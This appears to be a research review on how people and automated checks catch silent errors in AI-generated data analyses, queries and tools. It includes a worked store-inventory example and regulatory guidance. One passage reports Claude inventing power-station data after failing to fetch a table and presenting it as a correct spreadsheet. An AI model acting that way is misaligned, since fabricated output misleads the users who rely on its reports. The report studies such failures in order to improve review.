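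Some descriptions also gave participants little they could judge. One compared two sales models by mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual sales, and reported about 133,936,095 for the better model. That figure is in squared units, but its square root, about 11,573, is in the same units as sales, so a manager could compare it with a normal week's sales. Several participants wanted graphs or concrete forecasts instead of such measures, and a chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

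Virk and Liu suspected that readers had trouble spotting the AI's decisions in paragraphs of text and could not think of alternatives to them. In a second survey, 18 new participants each judged four answers divided into labelled steps and four that also gave two alternatives for every step. Nine people saw each version of each answer.

The clearest change was in the price task. Eight of nine participants noticed that the AI had tested only one price when the answer was divided into steps, compared with five of ten who read the plain text. When the alternatives were added, four of nine noticed. With groups this small, gaps like these would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the layout had no effect. The second survey also used newly generated answers, so the layout was not the only difference between the two surveys.

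Participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks, although those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. On three tasks, including the price task, steps alone worked better. Two participants said the alternatives were too technical or focused too much on methods. Virk and Liu suggest that alternatives may make people think harder in general, but they call this early evidence.

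### Users who can read the code

People who can read a query might catch more errors. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 questions from the BIRD benchmark to 20 professionals and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten typed the questions into a commercial tool based on GPT-4o, which wrote a query that they could inspect, edit and run. The other ten wrote their own queries. Everyone received hints about which columns and operations to use. The experiment used the spring 2025 version of GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

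People using the AI tool answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for those writing by hand. The gap of 18 percentage points could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one session in which the tool kept timing out. People using the tool spent about 31% less time per question, so the two groups gave a similar number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the tool and 4.2 without.

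Most of the wrong answers were silent failures. Participants' positive remarks while they worked did not reliably predict whether their answers were right. The results do not show how often users overlooked a mistake in a generated query, since some may have noticed one but failed to fix it. Some answers marked wrong may also have been right, because the audit described earlier found many faulty reference answers in BIRD.

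Experts can also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas analyzed the same four datasets and reached different results. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields then read a structured summary of each analysis, listing the outcome, sample restrictions, control variables and statistical model. They did not know that an AI had produced the analysis, or which persona it had been given. For 31 of 40 analyses, two of the three reviewers found no major methodological error.

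The summaries stated the decisions much as named properties would, and the reviewers were trained to assess them. The reviewers could still approve analyses from both sides, because several choices of sample and controls can be reasonable. A summary of one analysis does not show the result of a different reasonable choice. Readers learn that only by seeing the alternatives together with their results, and the marketing survey presented alternatives without results.

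### Displays that show filters and calculations

Several research groups have tried to make generated queries easier to check, with conflicting results. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an experiment by Ning and colleagues that compared a step-by-step explanation, a diagram of the query and a dialogue with the user. None of the three significantly improved accuracy or speed over simply editing the SQL. Participants preferred the step-by-step explanation, and non-experts found it more useful, so users' preference for a display is poor evidence that it helps. The dialogue often introduced new errors.

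SQLucid highlights how each part of a question corresponds to part of the query and lets the user edit the explanation. In a study, 30 participants completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, against 67% and 56% with two earlier tools. The study compared SQLucid with other aids, not with plain SQL, so it does not contradict the finding of no benefit. Ning and colleagues attributed their own result mainly to harder errors, and noted that their tools gave users little help in checking a repair.

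Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, linked individual figures in a chatbot's answer to the steps that produced them. In their example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of South African mobile shoppers abandon their purchase between the cart and the checkout. Pointing at the figure opens a panel that lists the two filters (mobile devices, South Africa) and shows the calculation, which subtracts the 36% of visitors who reached the checkout from the 67.3% who put something in the cart. The panel shows that 31.3% is a share of all the visitors. As a share of those who had put something in the cart, it would be 31.3/67.3, or about 47%.

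In November 2026 the researchers reported an experiment with 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis, though many described themselves as beginners. Each person rated ten statements about an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four were wrong, and two of those came from a dropped filter. One, for example, gave email's share of traffic among visitors aged 45 to 70, but the calculation covered visitors of all ages. Thirty people saw each display:

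| Shown with the statement | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Steps, with the inconsistency marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without an explanation, people rated the wrong statements at least as highly as the correct ones. Seeing the code helped, but the average rating of wrong statements was still at the midpoint of the scale. One participant found the statements accurate because they "mostly matched the code outputs", but wrong statements also match the outputs when the code itself lacks a filter.

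The steps appear to have worked very well, but the display also coloured the wrong statement and the conflicting step red, so participants only had to believe a warning. In the system this experiment imitates, a second AI agent recalculates each statement and decides what to mark. If that agent dropped the same filter, the wrong statement would appear blue, the colour for confirmed claims.

An earlier experiment by Law and colleagues, also with 90 people, used only correct statements and no red marks. The steps raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.55. Neither experiment showed people a wrong statement with unmarked steps, which is what users would see if the software missed the error. Those steps might reveal the missing filter or make the wrong figure more convincing.

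### Why people miss errors

A person can miss an error because nothing on the screen shows the decision behind it, because they lack the knowledge to judge that decision, or because they do not look. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same chart. Naming a property of the chart helps more with some of them than with others.

The mean and total charts are the clearest example of a decision that doesn't appear on screen. Claude's undisclosed omissions are another, and about a third of ChatGPT's charts had no description of what they plotted. Displaying these decisions as named properties addresses the problem directly, as long as the display includes values that the model left out and the software filled in. The price task also suggests that users find a decision more easily in a labelled step than in a paragraph.

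Reviewers can miss an error when the evidence for it is scattered, even if they have all the files. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research agent that keeps a separate record of each query, with its results and code. Its developers planted 25 false claims among 50 and asked AI auditors to find them. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. The developers ran a similar test on the less organized files of an ordinary coding agent. All three auditors missed that a report had dropped a warning about using the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it, because the evidence was spread across separate experiments. A human reader with less time could easily miss it too.

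The business users missed some errors because they lacked the knowledge to catch them. One participant thought that there should be more data for testing a model than for training it, which is the reverse of normal practice. A named property such as `metric: mean squared error` would not have helped, because users need to know some statistics to judge it. But anyone can compare `prices tested: 1000` with a request for prices from $800 to $1,200. Named properties are therefore most useful to non-specialists when they describe decisions in the same terms as the user's request.

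Users sometimes miss errors even when they have the knowledge to catch them. Marketing professionals know that holidays affect sales, but most did not apply that knowledge to an unfamiliar kind of analysis. The users of MUSE, described earlier, likewise did not act on most warnings about the meaning of the data. A field such as `holidays: not included` might have prompted the marketing professionals to object, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it.

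The evidence that people do not check comes mainly from the novices, who attempted to three times in 60 sessions. However, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the US, in which about 75% of those who answered the question said they check AI output at least some of the time. They may be exaggerating or thinking of other tasks. One common way of checking was to compare the output with other online sources, which works for a historical date but not for a figure calculated from a company's own email log.

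Users who checked less did not always get worse results. In the MUSE study, Chen and colleagues classed three of the 15 participants as delegators, who largely trusted the agent, and four as auditors, who inspected its work carefully. The delegators completed five of their six tasks correctly and the auditors seven of eight. These groups are too small to compare, and two of the three delegators described themselves as experts with such agents. But users who do not check the agent's work can still do well when that work is correct.

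A visible error sometimes leads users to find hidden ones. In the visualization magazine Nightingale, a data professional describes asking Claude in March 2026 to turn a Wikipedia table of power stations into a spreadsheet. The result was neatly formatted but lacked the latitude and longitude columns, so she checked the rest and found that most of the power output figures were wrong. Claude had failed to fetch the table and had made up the data. The same request in a new chat produced correct data. If the first spreadsheet had included invented coordinates, she might not have checked the other figures.

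Stating a chart's properties beneath it can make checking quicker, but people may not read them. To ask ChatGPT how it combined the values, a user has to think of the question and send another message, while reading "mean per film" under a chart takes a second. We don't know whether novices would read such a line, because the charts in *Vibe Visualizing* gave them little information of this kind. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same chart with a missing filter, stating the scope under the chart for half of the participants, and asking half of each group to look for mistakes. If people found the error only when asked, the main problem would be that they do not look. If they missed it even when asked and shown the scope, stating the scope would not be enough.

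## Reviewing a tool before people rely on it

A reviewer can combine the checks from the earlier cases into seven steps, though none of the studies tested the whole sequence. The example below is invented, so it shows which faults each step can find but not how often a reviewer would find them.

### A store tool with two faults

A retail manager asks a model, "Which northern stores need more stock to bring stock-outs below 5% without raising total inventory?" A store's stock-out rate is the share of its products that are missing from the shelves on an average day. The chain has six stores of equal size. Suppose every 100 units added to a northern store lower its rate by one percentage point, and every 100 units removed raise it by one. Each southern store has 400 units it could give up without affecting its rate.

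| | Stock-outs now | Correct plan | Faulty tool's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (north) | 10% | +600 units | +300 units |
| Birch (north) | 8% | +300 units | +100 units |
| Cedar (north) | 6% | +100 units | No change |
| Three southern stores | 3% each | −1,000 units in all | No change |
| Total inventory | | No change | +400 units |
| Northern average after the change | 8% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

Both plans add 100 units at a time to the store with the highest stock-out rate until the average falls below 5%. But the faulty tool averages over all six stores, because its code doesn't select the northern ones until it draws the chart. It also has no limit on total inventory. Its page charts the extra stock for the northern stores under the message "Stock-outs fall from 5.5% to 4.8%", and nothing on the page looks wrong.

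| Step | Filter applied only to the display | Missing inventory limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the intended properties | Not yet | Not yet |
| 2. Compare them with the specification or code | Only by tracing the code | Yes, if the reader notices the gap |
| 3. List the defaults that took effect | No | Yes, if the list includes "no limit" |
| 4. Confirm that controls and filters reach the calculation | Yes | No |
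| 5. Run behavioural tests | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Compare with independently solved cases | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Repeat after changes | If it returns | If it returns |

### Comparing the tool with a written intention

Before opening the tool, the manager writes down what it should do. The scope is the three northern stores, the outcome is their average stock-out rate, and the change is how much stock each store holds. The objective is a rate below 5%, and the constraint is that the whole chain holds no more stock than today.

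Writing this down makes the manager settle details that the question left open. If every northern store had to be below 5%, the plan would need 1,200 extra units instead of 1,000. If "total inventory" meant only the northern stores' stock, there would be no solution, because moving stock among those three stores leaves their average at 8%. The manager should make these choices before seeing the 4.8%, because seeing a finished answer makes the interpretation behind it seem natural. This step can't catch the manager's own mistakes. If the manager forgets the inventory limit, the later comparisons will probably leave it out too.

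The manager then compares the list with the tool's specification, or with its code if it has no specification. Suppose the model supplied a summary with the code: "Scope: northern stores. Target: stock-outs below 5%." The manager would notice that the summary omits the inventory limit on the list. But the scope matches, so the manager would miss the faulty filter. Someone who reads the code could find it, but only by noticing that the line selecting northern stores comes after the calculation.

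A list of defaults covers decisions that neither the manager nor the model specified, such as which months of records the tool uses. If the software has a setting for maximum inventory, the list might show "maximum inventory: none". Code written directly from the question may have no such setting, and although a model can list the code's assumptions, it may omit the inventory limit again. The list of defaults won't expose the faulty filter, because the code sets that filter explicitly.

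### How many errors people find by reading

These comparisons depend on people noticing what is wrong or missing. Researchers have studied this for decades in spreadsheets, where a wrong formula also displays a normal-looking number. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), people are 95% to 98% accurate when they write formulas, but individual inspectors found only 50% to 60% of planted errors, even when they examined every formula. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants.

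Proofreaders also miss silent errors more often than visible ones. They catch about 85% to 95% of typing errors that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word, such as "love" for "live".

Planted errors might be easier or harder to find than real ones. So in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) had people inspect spreadsheets with mistakes that other people had made naturally. The detection rates were similar to those for planted errors. Two checking programs, including the one built into Excel, were almost useless on the same spreadsheets.

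Group inspection works better. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes it as the only method with demonstrated success, but even exhausting cell-by-cell inspection by a group catches only about 80% of errors. If each person found 60% and people missed errors independently, two people would find 84% and three would find 94%. The actual rate of about 80% suggests that some errors are hard for everyone to find.

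Omissions may be among these, since the business users described earlier were worse at spotting a missing step than a wrong one. Omissions are also common, and made up 31% and 53% of the errors in two experiments where people built spreadsheets. People wrote the formulas in those experiments, so the rates for model-written code may differ. If a reader had an independent 60% chance of finding each of the two faults in the store tool, the reader would find both 36% of the time and neither 16% of the time.

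### Testing the running tool

To check whether the calculation uses the region filter, the manager can switch the region from north to south. The chart changes, but the message still reports a fall from 5.5% to 4.8%, while a correct tool would show the southern average of 3%. A manager who checked only that something on the screen changed would miss the fault. A count of the stores used in the calculation would also reveal it, because the count would be six instead of three. Switching regions can't reveal the missing inventory limit, because the tool has no control for it.

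A behavioural test can find the faulty filter even if the page has no region menu. The manager raises one southern store's rate from 3% to 9% in a copy of the data. The current northern average should stay the same, but the faulty tool's figure rises from 5.5% to 6.5%. Checking the recommended quantities would be a worse test, because a correct tool may take stock from that southern store, so its recommendations could rightly change too.

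To check the inventory limit, the manager adds up the recommended changes. The total should be zero or less, but it is 400 units. This test needs a demanding target. If the target were 6%, the faulty tool would pass, because its average over all six stores is already 5.5% and it would recommend no changes. As with optimization models, passing such tests doesn't prove that a tool is correct. If the stores record a stock-out only when a customer complains, the tool can pass every test and still report misleading rates.

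Next, a colleague solves a small case from the manager's question without seeing the tool's answer. The northern rates add up to 24 points, but they must total less than 15 for the average to be below 5%. The stores therefore need 1,000 extra units, while the tool recommended 400.

The test cases should expose faults by making them change the answer. If the northern and southern stores had the same average, a tool that wrongly averaged over all six would still give the right current rate. A useful second case has no spare stock in the south, so the correct answer is that the chain can't reach the target. A tool without an inventory limit would still offer a plan. The colleague can also make mistakes. Neither case tests whether 100 extra units lower the rate by one point, which the manager can check only against later stock records.

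The manager repeats the tests after any change to the tool, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Suppose the model moves the northern filter to the start of the code and adds the inventory limit. The limit now covers only northern stock, so the tool reports that the target cannot be met. The manager can spot the error immediately from the colleague's solution, which takes 1,000 units from the south.

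New data can also break a tool that used to work. If the chain opens a store with the region code "north-east", a filter for "north" may leave it out. The old tests would still pass on the old data, so the manager should also check the number of stores against a current list.

### What dashboard makers do

For *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who build, study or advise on dashboards. All used language models in some form. Seven said that AI-generated visualizations look convincing but are hard to verify.

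One participant, a US developer of tools that use language models to build dashboards, described using a language model as a judge alongside weekly sessions where people test the output. Weekly sessions suit a dashboard that stays in use for months, but they may come too late for a tool that a model writes on Tuesday for a decision on Wednesday. They can still reveal recurring faults in the system that writes the tools.

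To reduce errors, two participants also restricted the model, for example by limiting it to one data source. A consultant said that someone still has to discuss a dashboard with the people who requested it and get their approval before it goes into regular use. He recalled that AI had written an incorrect business figure into a mock-up's code as a fixed number. Changing a filter can expose this kind of error. He also recalled an AI-generated chart that sorted the months alphabetically, much like the ferry chart described earlier.

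The interviews don't show how many errors these routines catch. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) gives figures for an automated check in a spreadsheet agent made by the author's own company, Leni. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 to edit spreadsheets. Separate software recalculated every formula, and a small model trained for the purpose compared the results with the request. In April 2026, the agent completed 365 of 400 tasks correctly, including six that would have failed without the check. The check caught about 20% of the tasks that would otherwise have failed, and the agent then fixed about 75% of those.

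When the model that had edited the spreadsheet also did the comparison, the check rescued only two tasks. These numbers are small and the second test was preliminary, but they fit the earlier evidence that models judge their own work poorly.

Dastidar also gives a condition for when an automatic check does more good than harm:

(1 − *p*)*cr* > *pfb*

Here *p* is the chance that the output is correct before the check. The check catches a share *c* of the errors, and the system repairs a share *r* of the caught errors. The check wrongly flags a share *f* of the correct outputs, and the attempted repair breaks a share *b* of those.

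In the study of logic and planning problems described earlier, repairs after self-review broke 11.8% of the correct answers, so *fb* was 0.118. If 90% of a system's outputs were right and its repairs broke the same share of them, they would break 10.6% of all outputs. Only 10% were wrong to begin with, so the check would leave more errors than it started with even if it fixed every original one. Sending flagged outputs to a person would avoid damage from automatic repairs but take that person's time.

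### What US regulators expect

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. A 2016 law exempts software that gives recommendations to health professionals if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria.

The fourth criterion is that developers intend the software to let a professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the intended patients, the required inputs, and the methods, data and validation studies behind the recommendations. The output should also identify missing or unexpected input values. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review.

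A professional who can review the basis may still miss a silent failure. The store tool's stated scope is right, but its code uses a different one. A medical tool could likewise describe the right patients but use other patients' records. The professional might then approve the stated basis without learning that the code doesn't follow it.

The exemption depends on what the software is for, so a tool isn't exempt just because a language model wrote it. But the FDA's recommendations for independent review don't mention tools written on demand. They depend on a developer preparing descriptions and validation studies in advance, which is hard for a tool that a doctor requests during a consultation. The guidance is not binding, although the law it interprets is.

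In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, covers methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Under its principles, validators assess a model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and compare its outputs with real results. Validation generally happens before first use, and the bank keeps monitoring the model afterwards. If an urgent need leaves no time for validation, the bank can limit how people use the model or watch it more closely. The people who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough standing to get it changed.

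The regulators expect more rigorous checks on models that matter more to the business. They consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticize a bank simply for not following it.

It is less clear how the guidance applies to a generated tool. The guidance excludes generative AI, AI agents, and simple arithmetic such as that in spreadsheets, so it doesn't cover the language model that writes a tool or a generated dashboard that only divides one count by another. But it does apply to statistical models and to AI that is not generative. On a plain reading, it would therefore cover a generated what-if tool that predicts loan defaults with a random forest, even though a language model wrote the tool. The regulators don't discuss this case.

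One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has since addressed generative AI separately. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its bank examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, which the agency now calls "Super Intelligence". The framework applies mainly to generative AI and AI agents. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as a failure's potential consequences grow, while technical sophistication matters less. For example, a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

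The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the framework's suggestions. Before deploying a system, and again after a material change, a bank may document what the system should and should not do, which data it can use, and when a person must review its output. This resembles the first and last steps of the store review. The framework could cover a system that writes analytical tools, but it sets no requirements for banks.

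### Why failures in use may go unreported

The errors described so far mostly come from benchmarks, experiments and drafts. The welding-workshop simulation, which experts published with the wrong crane rule, comes closest to a failure in practice, but people built that model, not AI. None of these cases documents a silent failure in an AI-generated tool leading to a harmful decision, so the evidence doesn't show how often such failures cause harm.

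Silent failures could be common even if few are reported, because they produce no error message. If the chain follows the faulty plan, northern stock-outs fall from 8% to 6.7%, which looks like progress, and the manager may blame late deliveries for the missed target. To find the real cause, someone would have to reopen the tool, which may no longer exist if the manager needed it for only one question.

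Even the people who build dashboards may not hear about problems. In interviews by Dhanoa and colleagues, five participants said they got too little feedback from users, and two said that tracking how people used their dashboards was limited or prohibited. A company that finds such an error has little reason to publish it, and may record it as an ordinary analyst's mistake.

### How much review is worth its cost

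Fekete, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era*, use "verification cost" for the time and effort needed to assess an output. A simple rule is that a review is worth doing if

*qdH* > *C*

where *q* is the chance that the tool has a fault that would change the decision, *d* is the chance that the review finds it in time, *H* is the cost of the wrong decision and *C* is the cost of the review.

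Suppose the store tool has a 10% chance of such a fault, a wrong plan would cost $5,000, and one reader has a 60% chance of finding the fault. The review then saves $300 on average, which is more than the $120 cost of two hours' reading at $60 an hour. If a second reader raises the chance of finding the fault from 60% to 80%, that saves only another $100 on average, which is less than the additional $120 cost. But if the chain uses the tool for ten such decisions, the second review saves $1,000 on average.

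The quickest checks are worthwhile for almost any decision. Adding up the recommended changes takes a minute and reveals the missing inventory limit. Switching the region takes even less time and reveals the faulty filter. A manager who is short of time could write down what the tool is meant to do, run these two tests, and read the code only if the decision is expensive or hard to reverse.

The value of *q* is difficult to estimate because the error rates in the earlier studies range widely and mostly concern older models and deliberately difficult questions. A company could estimate its own rate by fully reviewing a random sample of its generated tools and recording the faults. This estimate would still be too low, because the reviewers would miss some faults.

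Review also reduces the time a generated tool saves. Several of the dashboard experts said language models improved their work or let them attempt more, but did not necessarily make the work faster. With six stores, the colleague's hand calculation already answers the manager's question, so the tool adds nothing. A full hand calculation for 600 stores would take too long, but the colleague can still solve a six-store case by hand and compare the tool's result.
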